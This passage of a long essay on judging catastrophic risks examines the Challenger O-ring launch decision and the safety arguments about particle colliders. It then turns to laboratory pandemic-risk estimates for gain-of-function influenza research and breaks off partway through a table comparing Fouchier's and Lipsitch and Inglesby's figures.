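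The coldest previous launch was in January 1985, with a calculated O-ring temperature of 53°F (12°C). On that flight, hot gas leaked past the primary seal in two joints and turned the grease between the rings "jet black". For the morning of 28 January 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reconstructs from testimony what happened when Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard the forecast.

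At about 8:45 that evening, Thiokol's engineers began presenting their data by phone to NASA staff at Kennedy Space Center in Florida and Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended waiting until the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't and knew only that the cold was taking them "away from goodness".

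Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, disputed the reasoning, and some of his points were good. Gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. O-rings had sealed at 30°F in two laboratory tests, although the tests did not use a real joint. The proposed limit was the temperature of the coldest flight so far. Thiokol was also asking for a new launch rule the day before a launch, after 24 successful flights without one. Mulloy said that under such a rule NASA might not be able to launch until April. His colleague George Hardy said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

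Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about 30. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, used photographs and a sketch to argue again for delay, until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed to recommend launching. They reasoned that the primary seal could survive three times the worst erosion yet seen, and that the backup would hold if the primary failed. According to Boisjoly, no engineer in the room ever spoke in favour of launching.

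Witnesses disagreed about how hard NASA had pushed Thiokol. Allan McDonald, the company's representative at Kennedy, testified that NASA had directed it to reassess its data. Mulloy denied this, and Mason said the remarks from Marshall had made little difference to him. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer.

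Lund explained that Thiokol was used to proving to NASA that it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and that it could not prove absolutely that the motor would fail. Boisjoly described the same reversal. Inconclusive evidence counts against whichever side has the burden of proof, so Thiokol's data required a delay if the company had to show that launching was safe, but allowed a launch if it had to show that launching was unsafe.

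Expected value gives a better reason for putting the burden of proof on those who wanted to launch. Thiokol had first suggested that afternoon that NASA wait until noon or later, when the air would be warmer. If that delay was a thousandth as bad as losing the crew and the vehicle, launching in the cold was right only if the cold added less than 1 in 1,000 to the probability of that loss, and nobody could show that it did. Mulloy was worried about a more disruptive outcome, a permanent 53°F rule that could close the launch site for much of the winter. But NASA could have postponed this launch without adopting the rule, and used the time to test the seals in the cold.

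The officials with authority over the launch made their decision without knowing about the argument that had just ended. Mulloy telephoned the Shuttle programme's manager, Arnold Aldrich, at about 11:30 that night to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the dispute. Mulloy considered it a matter for his own level of management, which had resolved it. The launch director later told the commission he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known about the dispute.

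### The flights missing from the comparison

During the teleconference, the participants compared two flights with damaged seals, one at 53°F and one at 75°F, and some concluded that temperature made no clear difference. The commission found that the managers had looked only at the seven flights with damage, which were scattered between 53°F and 75°F. Including the other 17 flights, which had no damage, shows that damage was more common at lower temperatures.

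| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights with damage | Flights without damage | Share with damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 | 15% |

Someone who sees only the column of damaged flights sees four cold ones and three warm ones, which looks like an even split. What matters is how often flights at each temperature had damage, and nobody can work that out without counting the undamaged flights. If temperature had no effect, the chance that the four coldest of 24 flights would all be among the seven with damage is about 1 in 300. (That somewhat overstates the evidence, since the commission could choose where to divide cold from warm after seeing the data.)

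The complete table would have strengthened Boisjoly's case, but it would not have proved that *Challenger* would be lost. The Rogers Commission wrote that damage was almost certain below 65°F, but damage had never destroyed a Shuttle. A manager determined to launch could have replied that the seals would probably leak a little, as before. The air temperature at launch was 36°F, 15 degrees below that of any earlier launch, according to the commission text in the Los Angeles Times (1986). The table has no entries below 53°F, so although the data gave good reason to expect trouble, they could not show how much.

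### Normalisation of deviance

By that evening NASA and Thiokol had been accepting damaged O-rings for years. The original design allowed for no erosion. When seals came back eroded, Thiokol calculated that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches and showed that a seal would still hold with 0.095 inches missing, a margin of about 5%. Later tests raised the tolerable amount to 0.125 inches. In April 1985 a seal in a nozzle joint eroded by 0.171 inches, though the latest predicted maximum was 0.070. NASA imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until the problem was dealt with, and Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row.

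On the January 1985 flight, erosion reached a third of a seal's radius. In an experiment, a seal had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman disagreed, comparing the seal to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under the expected load. Such a bridge has no safety factor, because its designers did not intend the beam to crack. He also compared flying again after such damage to Russian roulette, where surviving one shot gives little assurance of surviving the next.

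The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Engineers study an unexpected problem and find a reason to think it tolerable. The next flight returns safely, which seems to confirm their reasoning. People come to expect the problem and judge the next, larger one against that new standard. This can happen without anyone taking a reckless gamble or knowingly breaking a rule. On Vaughan's account, the managers mostly followed NASA's procedures, and each step looked reasonable to the people taking it.

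Standards also slipped for the main engines, which provide some independent evidence because different people worked on them. NASA originally followed a civil aviation rule that two sample engines had to run without failure for twice the time being certified, and it counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. By 1986 it allowed certain blades to run at full power for 1,375 seconds, the point at which inspectors had found the earliest cracks, and counted only a completely broken blade as a failure. But standards did not slip everywhere. Feynman praised the Shuttle's software group, where a separate team looked for errors as if it were a hostile customer and treated each one as serious.

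Critics object that Vaughan excuses people who should have known better. Another sociologist, Charles Perrow, argued that a cultural explanation hides the use of power, because managers overrode engineers who had told them not to launch. The documents partly support this objection. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned Lund in writing of a catastrophe with "loss of human life", and in October his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report with "HELP!" These men had not come to regard the damage as normal. But in August Thiokol told NASA headquarters that it was safe to keep flying, and Boisjoly himself was comfortable with launches within past experience.

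Vaughan's account seems right about the years of gradual acceptance but less convincing about the evening before the launch. A 53°F limit would have kept the Shuttle within the conditions everyone had already learned to accept. Pressure and the reversed burden of proof better explain why the managers went outside those conditions.

Hindsight is also a problem. Every Shuttle flew with known defects, and most of those defects never caused an accident. *Going Back to Space Is Still a Roll of the Dice*, in the Los Angeles Times, notes that many things nearly went wrong on the successful flights and that some of the dangers people had feared for *Challenger* did not materialise. If investigators can call a tolerated defect deviance only after an accident, the idea is of little use beforehand. Feynman's test is more practical because it accepts a problem that has done no harm so far only if engineers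 completely understand it. The commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol fully understood how the joint sealed. Insulating foam had also struck Shuttles on many flights without disaster before a piece broke *Columbia*'s wing and the Shuttle was lost.

### What NASA owed the crew and Congress

NASA's defenders can correctly say that nobody can prove an experimental vehicle safe before it flies. To be 95% confident that the chance of loss was below 1 in 1,000 per flight, NASA would have needed about 3,000 flights without a loss, and for 1 in 100,000 it would have needed about 300,000. Even the 24 successful flights before *Challenger* were compatible, at the same confidence level, with a risk of almost 12% per flight. Requiring statistical proof of safety would in effect prevent new spacecraft from ever flying, and test pilots have always accepted flying without it.

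The defence justifies flying at an unknown risk, but not adding to that risk by launching in untested cold when NASA could have waited. It also fits badly with how NASA described the Shuttle. Big Think quotes a plan for test flights to resolve "all unknowns" before NASA certified the vehicle for "operational" flights. Christa McAuliffe, one of the seven people on *Challenger*, was a schoolteacher. Feynman thought the most serious consequence of the managers' estimate was that it encouraged ordinary citizens to fly as if the Shuttle were as safe as an airliner.

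If the Shuttle was experimental, its crews needed to know that the engineers who worked on it put the chance of losing it near 1 in 100, and that managers gave a far lower figure without data to support it. They also needed to know that NASA had officially classed the booster joint as having no reliable backup since 1982, and was waiving a launch constraint on every flight. Even a crew that accepted these risks would not have agreed to the added risk of launching in the cold. General Donald Kutyna, a member of the commission, told Mulloy that after a two-hour argument with Boeing about whether a wing would fall off, he himself would at least mention it to the pilot. A crew cannot review every technical question that managers settle before a launch, but few can be as important as a written recommendation from the booster's manufacturer not to launch.

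Congress needed to know what the estimates meant for a whole programme. Over 100 flights, a risk of 1 in 100,000 per flight gives a 0.1% chance of losing at least one Shuttle, while the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 gives a 63% chance. If the engineers were right, Congress was paying for a programme that would probably kill a crew, and it could have asked whether each cargo needed a crewed flight. NASA might have feared a repeat of Apollo, when a much too gloomy forecast could have ended a programme that succeeded. It would have been better to address that fear by publishing the range of estimates with the evidence for each, so that Congress could see how uncertain they were. Feynman accepted that the government might not support the Shuttle if NASA described it honestly and realistically.

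## Particle colliders: how far a safety argument can be trusted

Two losses in 135 flights eventually showed how wrong NASA's managers had been about the Shuttle, but no accident record can test physicists' claims that particle colliders are safe, because the accidents people feared would have destroyed the Earth. Colliders smash particles together at close to the speed of light so that physicists can study what comes out. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, collides gold nuclei. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, collides protons and lead nuclei at much higher energies. Before each machine started, physicists argued that a disaster was impossible or extremely unlikely, so the decision to go ahead depended on how far anyone could trust their arguments.

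### Strangelets, black holes and vacuum decay

In July 1999, *Scientific American* printed a letter about the danger of black holes at Brookhaven's Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that RHIC could not credibly make one, but he raised the possibility of a strangelet, which he compared to "ice-9", a fictional substance that freezes an ocean on contact. Although he called such a disaster "not plausible", questions about RHIC's safety spread through the press, as Eric Johnson recounts in *The Black Hole Case* (2009).

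Ordinary nuclei are made of two types of quark, and some theorists have speculated that matter containing a third type, the strange quark, might be more stable. A strangelet is a small lump of this matter. If it had a negative charge, it would attract nuclei, absorb them and keep growing until it had consumed the planet.

A collider could make a black hole only if space has extra dimensions that greatly strengthen gravity at tiny distances. Physicists expect any such black hole to evaporate almost instantly, as Stephen Hawking predicted. If the black hole didn't evaporate, it might settle inside the Earth and swallow the planet.

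Vacuum decay would be worse still. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, a high-energy collision might create a bubble of lower-energy vacuum, which would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked four physicists, including Jaffe, Busza and Wilczek, to review all three dangers. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* relied mainly on theory. The panel found that gravity in a RHIC collision would be too weak to form a black hole by a factor of 10²², even on generous assumptions. A strangelet disaster would require four things to be true: strange matter is stable in bulk, small lumps of it last long enough to do harm, they carry a negative charge, and a collision can produce one. The panel thought each unlikely. Strangelets would be cold and fragile, so they would be very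 hard to make in the heat of a heavy-ion collision.

Nobody can reliably calculate the properties of strange matter from the theory of quarks, however. The panel therefore also looked for evidence in nature.

### The cosmic-ray argument and its gap

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some hit the Earth with far more energy than any collider can supply. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) estimates that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the energy of an LHC collision have struck the Earth since it formed. By comparison, about 10¹⁷ collisions were expected in each of the LHC's two main detectors over its working life. Cosmic rays have therefore produced the equivalent of the whole LHC programme about 100,000 times on the Earth, a billion times on the Sun and 10³¹ times in the visible universe, and the Earth and the stars still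 exist.

The same reasoning also gave a bound for vacuum decay. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees estimated that about 10⁴⁷ comparable heavy-ion collisions had already happened close enough for their effects to have reached us. RHIC was to produce about 2 × 10¹¹ in ten years, so the probability that it would trigger vacuum decay was at most about 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

The argument is weaker for strangelets and black holes because a collider could produce slower ones than cosmic rays would. In a collider, two beams of equal energy meet head-on, and whatever they produce may be almost at rest. A cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, so the products fly onward at nearly the speed of light. A fast strangelet would probably break up in the Moon's soil before it could stop, and a fast neutral black hole could pass straight through the Earth. The survival of the Moon and the Earth might therefore be no evidence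 about slow strangelets or black holes.

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, used cosmic rays, which occasionally collide head-on in space, to put an upper limit on the risk from strangelets. A slow strangelet from such a collision would drift until a forming star swept it up, then convert the star to strange matter in an explosion like a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years. From this rate, Dar and colleagues calculated that the chance of a dangerous strangelet was below 10⁻¹⁹ per collision, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years at RHIC.

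But suppose a strangelet lasted more than a ten-millionth of a second and much less than the millions of years it takes a star to form. One created in space would decay harmlessly, while one created at RHIC would have time to stop in the surrounding material and start growing. Jaffe and colleagues thought this scenario highly contrived, but they conceded that worst-case assumptions left "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the danger. They also objected that nobody can set any limit if critics may assume arbitrarily bad physics. Their objection is fair, but it means the case for RHIC depended on theory after all.

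Dar and colleagues calculated that the supernova argument's safety margin was about 50,000 times smaller for the LHC's lead collisions, which would allow a risk of about one in 1,000 over ten years. Ellis and colleagues therefore relied more on measurements from RHIC. These fitted a model in which collisions behave like a hot furnace, and they suggested that strangelets, if they exist, are even harder to make at higher energies. The LHC's first thousand heavy-ion collisions would be enough for an initial check of the model. Small, informative steps like this make testing first worthwhile, but they don't protect against a disaster during the test itself.

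### Closing the gap with dense stars

Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, dealt with slow black holes in three stages, first giving reasons to expect any black hole from the LHC to decay. If quarks can combine into a black hole, quantum theory allows the black hole to turn back into ordinary particles, so it should decay almost at once. This argument supports Hawking's prediction that black holes decay, which no experiment had directly confirmed.

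They then assumed that the black holes were stable. Most would start with an electric charge, because the quarks that formed them have one. Electrical forces would slow even a fast charged black hole until it stopped inside the Earth or the Sun. If such black holes were dangerous, the ones produced by cosmic rays would already have destroyed both. This argument doesn't cover black holes that lose their charge, but the process that removes charge rests on quantum principles very similar to those behind Hawking's evaporation. Someone who rejects evaporation therefore has trouble explaining how the black holes become neutral.

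Finally, Giddings and Mangano supposed that the black holes were both stable and neutral. White dwarfs and neutron stars, the remains of dead stars, are so dense that they would stop even fast neutral black holes. The safety argument depends on the distance at which the stronger gravity of the extra dimensions gives way to ordinary gravity. If this is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would grow too slowly to destroy the Earth before the end of the planet's natural life. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can still see. The two ranges overlap, so at least one argument applies at every distance.

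This is a bounding argument, like LA-602 on atmospheric ignition. Giddings and Mangano assumed that black holes would grow as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in dense stars, and they used the worst case wherever they were uncertain. Their argument had better empirical support than LA-602, because astronomers could observe old dense stars, while the Manhattan Project had no measurements of nitrogen fusion. But it covers only a certain range of energies. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) therefore repeats the analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy.

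### Kent's multiplication

Dar and colleagues called their bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ "safe and stringent". The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent disagreed. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, had already looked for ways in which the bounds could fail. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, asked whether they would be reassuring even if they were correct. About 6 billion people were alive, so he multiplied:

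2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120 expected deaths.

The same multiplication for the other bounds gives a wide range.

| Evidence | Upper bound on the risk over RHIC's ten years | Expected deaths if the risk equals the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, iron hitting iron at the energy of an older accelerator | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Supernovae, if strangelets destroy a star quickly | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| Supernovae, if they destroy it slowly | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
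| Moon, gold hitting iron at the energy of an older accelerator | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Moon, iron hitting iron at RHIC's energy | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |
| Moon, gold hitting iron at RHIC's energy | 1 (no limit) | No limit |

The collisions most like those at RHIC are in the last row, and there the Moon's survival gives no protection at all.

Álvaro De Rújula, one of the physicists behind the supernova bound, told *New Scientist* it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. One possible objection is that the bound is only an upper limit, and the true risk is zero if no dangerous strangelets exist. Kent agreed, but he pointed out that anyone who offers a bound as sufficient reassurance must be willing to proceed even if the risk is that high. He doubted that any government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people, and a risk-averse society should dislike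 a small chance of killing everyone at least as much.

This criticism showed that physicists had misread their own figures, though it did not affect the theoretical case for RHIC. Dar and colleagues wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, but over that period their bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year adds up to 1, which places no limit on the risk. In their first version, Jaffe and colleagues described risks of up to about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but they removed that description after Kent complained.

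Kent later guessed how they had gone wrong. On their more cautious assumptions, if a disaster at RHIC were almost certain, cosmic rays should have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, which would almost certainly have been destroyed. But if the chance of disaster were one in 10,000, the expected number of strangelets would be one, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving. So the Moon's survival is overwhelming evidence against near-certain disaster, but little evidence against a one-in-10,000 chance.

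To work out how low the risk should have been, Kent started from British rules for nuclear waste, which aimed to keep the risk of accidents that might kill about five people below one in a million per year. Scaled up to the world's population, this gives a risk threshold of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. Counting the people who might live over the next billion years would lower it to about 10⁻²². Some people involved in policy at Brookhaven and CERN discussed a much looser "asteroid test", under which a new risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk of extinction from an asteroid, about 10⁻⁹ per year. Kent replied that an unavoidable danger doesn't justify adding an avoidable one. That seems right, but his own thresholds leave out the benefits of the research, as he acknowledged. He noted that a discovery that saved many lives might have a probability above 10⁻¹⁵. His most practical proposal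 was to agree on a threshold before anyone had an experiment to defend.

### What the Earth's survival can show

Hut and Rees's bound on vacuum decay has a different problem, because our survival is poor evidence that vacuum decay is rare. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Even if vacuum decay destroyed most regions of space every 10,000 years, the few remaining observers would look back on an unbroken history of survival, just as we do.

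Strangelets and black holes are easier to assess, because we would still be here to notice if one had destroyed Neptune or a distant star. Vacuum decay travels at the speed of light, so no one could see it before it reached them, and so Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age as evidence. If vacuum decay were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, because regions where planets formed later would probably be destroyed before they had observers. The Earth formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang, which is rather late. They concluded from this, with 99.9% confidence, that such catastrophes strike a given place less than about once in a billion years.

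They then assumed that natural collisions are at least 1,000 times more likely than accelerators to trigger a disaster, which put the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² per year. By Kent's multiplication, that is at most 0.006 expected deaths per year, far below the supernova bound. But over ten years, the new risk bound is more than 10²⁴ times higher than the earlier bound of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on vacuum decay, so correcting for observer selection removed most of the earlier bound's apparent precision.

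*Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* rejects even the corrected figure, arguing that the Earth's formation date is not evidence about planetary catastrophes in general. The objection is sound for dangers that destroy existing planets one at a time, because a planet cannot be destroyed before it forms, so a late formation date shows nothing about how common such dangers are. It is much weaker against Tegmark and Bostrom's use of the date for vacuum decay. Their factor of 1,000 also assumes that nature produces equivalent collisions, which was in doubt for strangelets because of the difference in speed.

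Both colliders have since run for years without harm, but the same selection effect makes this weak evidence that they were safe to start. The measurements physicists took at RHIC are stronger evidence.

### The chance that the argument is flawed

When physicists report a one-in-a-billion risk, they mean that the risk is one in a billion if their argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to include argument error. An argument is either sound or flawed. The probability that it is sound and disaster follows is P(sound) multiplied by the probability of disaster in that case, and the same goes for a flawed argument. Adding the two gives the full probability:

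P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(flawed),

where the vertical bar means "given that". Suppose the reported risk is 10⁻⁹, the chance of a flaw is 10⁻³, and the chance of disaster if there is a flaw is 10⁻⁴. Then

P(disaster) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁷,

about 100 times the reported figure. With the 6.5 billion people alive in 2008, the expected deaths rise from about 6.5 to about 650.

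Reporting a smaller probability hardly lowers the total risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk about the LHC. Replacing 10⁻⁹ with 10⁻⁴⁰ in the example lowers the total by only 1%, because almost all the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake.

The chance that a safety argument is flawed is hard to estimate, but there are rough ways to do it. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. The papers studied were mostly biomedical, and physicists may make fewer mistakes, but many errors never lead to a retraction. Another way is to count the steps in the argument. The supernova argument has about 30, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give about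 a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

A safety argument can be wrong in its underlying theory, in its model of the particular case (as at Castle Bravo), or in its arithmetic. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) says that later work in string theory undermined the assumptions behind Wilczek's 1999 dismissal of black holes. Kent's published critique misstated one of the bounds by a factor of two, an error he corrected in 2015 after Johnson asked about it.

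There is much less evidence for estimating the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, and Ord and colleagues admitted that people have very little idea what value to use. If the chance of a flaw is one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to keep expected deaths from the LHC below 1,000. They thought nobody should assume so low a value without a further argument.

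A physicist can reasonably reply that a flaw in a safety argument does not create a way to destroy the Earth. Jaffe and colleagues similarly said that the assumptions needed to evade the cosmic-ray bounds would not make dangerous strangelets any more likely. If the chance of disaster given a flaw were 10⁻⁸ instead of 10⁻⁴, the correction would be only 1%. But the 10⁻⁸ figure would need its own argument, which could also be wrong. The formula doesn't settle this disagreement, but it shows that the two sides differ mainly over how likely disaster is if the safety argument is flawed.

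Critics have also objected that the formula could forbid anything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses a related worry known as "Pascal's mugging", in which someone warns of a disaster so large that even a tiny probability of it seems decisive. Ord and colleagues replied that there is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as dangerous, and the two risks cancel out. This reply works less well for colliders than for pencils, because physicists had described specific ways a collision might cause a disaster and none in which leaving the machine off would. A collider's supporters therefore need to show that its benefits outweigh the remaining risk, or reduce that risk with more evidence.

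Independent arguments can greatly reduce the risk from argument error. Suppose physicists add a second safety argument, also with a one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw. If the flaws are unrelated, both arguments fail only once in a million, and argument error adds 10⁻¹⁰ to the risk in the example. If one flaw in ten affects both arguments, they fail together about once in 10,000, and argument error adds 10⁻⁸, a hundred times more. The Shuttle's backup seal was likewise worth much less because the same cause could defeat both seals.

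The three stages of Giddings and Mangano's argument meet this standard well. If Hawking was wrong about evaporation, black holes would probably keep their charge, so the failure of the first stage would strengthen the second. The third uses observations of stars that do not depend on whether black holes evaporate. Kent was more doubtful about combining the arguments for RHIC, because the strangelet bounds still rely on theory and could be wrong if the theory is.

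### Who should check a laboratory's safety claim

Marburger's four reviewers all came from outside Brookhaven, though he chose them. CERN's management commissioned the 2008 report from five physicists, four of whom worked in CERN's theory division. One of them, Mangano, had co-written a study that the official review of black holes relied on heavily. People who expect to use a machine, or whose colleagues do, have less reason to look for doubtful assumptions in its safety argument. Their involvement does not make the physics wrong, and anyone with the training could check the published calculations.

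Outsiders found several of the problems. Kent corrected the interpretation of the bounds, and the cosmologist Tegmark and the philosopher Bostrom raised the selection effect. Jaffe and colleagues thanked Kent and Walter Wagner for correspondence about short-lived strangelets. Wagner's letter to *Scientific American* had prompted Wilczek's reply.

A rival laboratory has the expertise to review a collider's safety and may gain from a delay, but it may also have reasons to want the collider found safe. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* notes that CERN could have benefited if RHIC had started late. Dar and colleagues, who worked at CERN, found RHIC safe, which counts slightly in favour of their honesty. But CERN was planning lead collisions of its own, and a finding that RHIC was dangerous would have cast doubt on those too.

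Kent wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to help assess its risks well before it was due to begin. Ord and colleagues favoured two teams, one trying to assess the risk objectively and the other trying to show that the danger was real, with each criticising the other's work over several rounds. Under either approach, it will be hard to find people who understand the physics but don't depend on the field for their careers. Money need not be an obstacle, since CERN helped fund Kent's critique. People other than physicists should also be involved. Physicists can best judge whether a strangelet would survive in lunar soil, but they have no special authority over how many expected deaths the public should accept.

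Reviewers also need the power to reopen a decision. Kent understood that the US government had approved RHIC based partly on the first version of the panel's report, which contained mistaken remarks about risk. As far as he knew, Brookhaven never asked for approval again after the panel corrected those remarks, and in April 2003 its website still directed readers to the uncorrected report.

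## Research on dangerous pathogens: estimates that differ by many orders of magnitude

Physicists who argued about colliders mostly accepted the same calculations and disagreed about their implications, whereas biologists have disagreed about the calculations themselves. Qualified scientists used the same accident records to estimate the chance that a laboratory would start an influenza pandemic, and their estimates differed by a factor of about 40 million. An earlier generation of biologists had dealt with an incalculable risk more smoothly.

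### The recombinant DNA pause and Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, producing recombinant DNA. *A Controversy On Tape* recounts that nobody knew for certain whether the resulting organisms might endanger public health. There were no past accidents from which to estimate the risk. Many of the researchers were biochemists, who had less experience than microbiologists in managing biological hazards, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*.

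In 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and other leading molecular biologists published a letter asking their colleagues to put off some of these experiments until an international conference had assessed the risks. The conference met at Asilomar, California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) point out in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that individual scientists organised it, rather than governments.

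The participants could not learn how dangerous the experiments were without doing some of them. *Trust in Science* quotes Philippe Kourilsky, who attended, describing the analysis of benefits and hazards as locked in "concentric circles of ignorance". The participants responded by sorting experiments by estimated risk and giving each class its own level of containment, using both laboratory barriers and safer host organisms. According to *Exploring the Impact of Tensions in Stakeholder Norms*, the matching would be intuitive at first and improve as knowledge grew. This required only a rough ranking of experiments by danger, not probabilities.

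The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the recommendations into guidelines in June 1976. Specialists who met in 1977 concluded that the weakened bacterium used in most of the work could not easily become one that spread among people. NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only modest precautions. Containment had let biologists learn in small steps. Option value depends on this kind of learning, which a new machine often does not allow.

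Critics objected that scientists had judged their own work. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground*, the meeting focused on the conditions under which the research should proceed rather than whether it should, though some absent scientists disagreed with that aim. The participants also had an interest in the outcome. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* records that Francis Black of Yale warned at an earlier Asilomar meeting, in 1973, that precautions would use up grant money and slow cancer research. He concluded that "it behooves us to accept some risk".

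In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, considered its own rules for recombinant DNA research, which it treated as a public health matter for people living near the laboratories. The challenge was reasonable because the neighbours would have shared the risk, even though the biologists turned out to be right about the science. To their credit, the biologists had stopped work voluntarily, which put them at some disadvantage.

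### Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate

The next major dispute concerned viruses that were already dangerous. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, reported making H5N1 bird flu transmissible between ferrets, which influenza researchers often use as a model for humans. H5N1 had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from person to person.

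Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues defended the work but announced a 60-day pause in January 2012. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* describes how they extended the pause and ended it after a year. In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. People usually call such work gain-of-function research, though the term also covers many harmless experiments.

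Two supporters of the pause, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the health security specialist Thomas Inglesby, then tried to put a number on the danger. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, multiplied three quantities, much as a probabilistic risk assessment combines the failure rates of parts:

1. **Accidental infections.** American laboratories handling closely regulated pathogens reported four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest containment level, over about 2,044 laboratory-years. That is about 0.2% per laboratory-year.
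2. **Spread.** Simple models put the chance that one infected worker would start a global outbreak at between 5% and 60%. The chance of a pandemic is therefore 0.01% to 0.12% per laboratory-year, and they rounded the upper figure to 0.1%.
3. **Deaths.** Past influenza pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, then about 7 billion. If between 1% and 60% of those infected died, the toll would be about 17 million to 1.6 billion.

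Lipsitch and Inglesby's article put the death toll of a pandemic at 2 million to 1.4 billion, which does not follow from these inputs. Their *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby* (2015) corrected the toll to between 20 million and 1.6 billion. Multiplying this by the chance of a pandemic gives an expected 2,000 to 1.6 million deaths for each year that one laboratory does such work.

The estimated risk was higher based on a second set of records, from government laboratories at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases. These laboratories had three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about one per 100 full-time worker-years. At that rate, each full-time worker, rather than each laboratory, would add a 0.05% to 0.6% chance of a pandemic per year.

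Lipsitch and Inglesby called the calculation illustrative and listed reasons it might be too high or too low. The laboratories doing these experiments had better containment than most, and a virus that spread among ferrets might not spread among people. But the 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at other containment levels, so the true infection rate at level 3 was probably higher than 0.2%.

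### Fouchier's reply

Fouchier answered in January 2015 that these figures ignored the precautions in his own laboratory. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, he began with the same accident reports, counted infections per worker instead of per laboratory, and reduced the estimated risk step by step. The table compares his result for a laboratory of ten workers with Lipsitch and Inglesby's result for an average laboratory.

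| Fouchier's assumption | Divides the risk by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Only viral infections count, and the reports contain none, which he treats as fewer than one | 4 | Accident reports, 2004–2010 |
| Ten people have access, compared with an average of 34 | 3.4 | The same reports |
| Sealed cabinets, protective equipment, training and working in pairs | 10 | His judgment |
| Vaccination prevents infection | 2.9 | About 65% efficacy in healthy adults |
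| Prompt antiviral treatment prevents infection | 5 | About 80% efficacy |
| Vaccinated and treated workers release less virus | 100 | His judgment, with supporting studies |
| Quarantine leaves an exposed worker with at most one contact, compared with about 100 | 100 | Erasmus MC policy and his judgment |
| Ferret-adapted viruses spread less well among people | 2 | His judgment |
| All eight together | About 40 million | |

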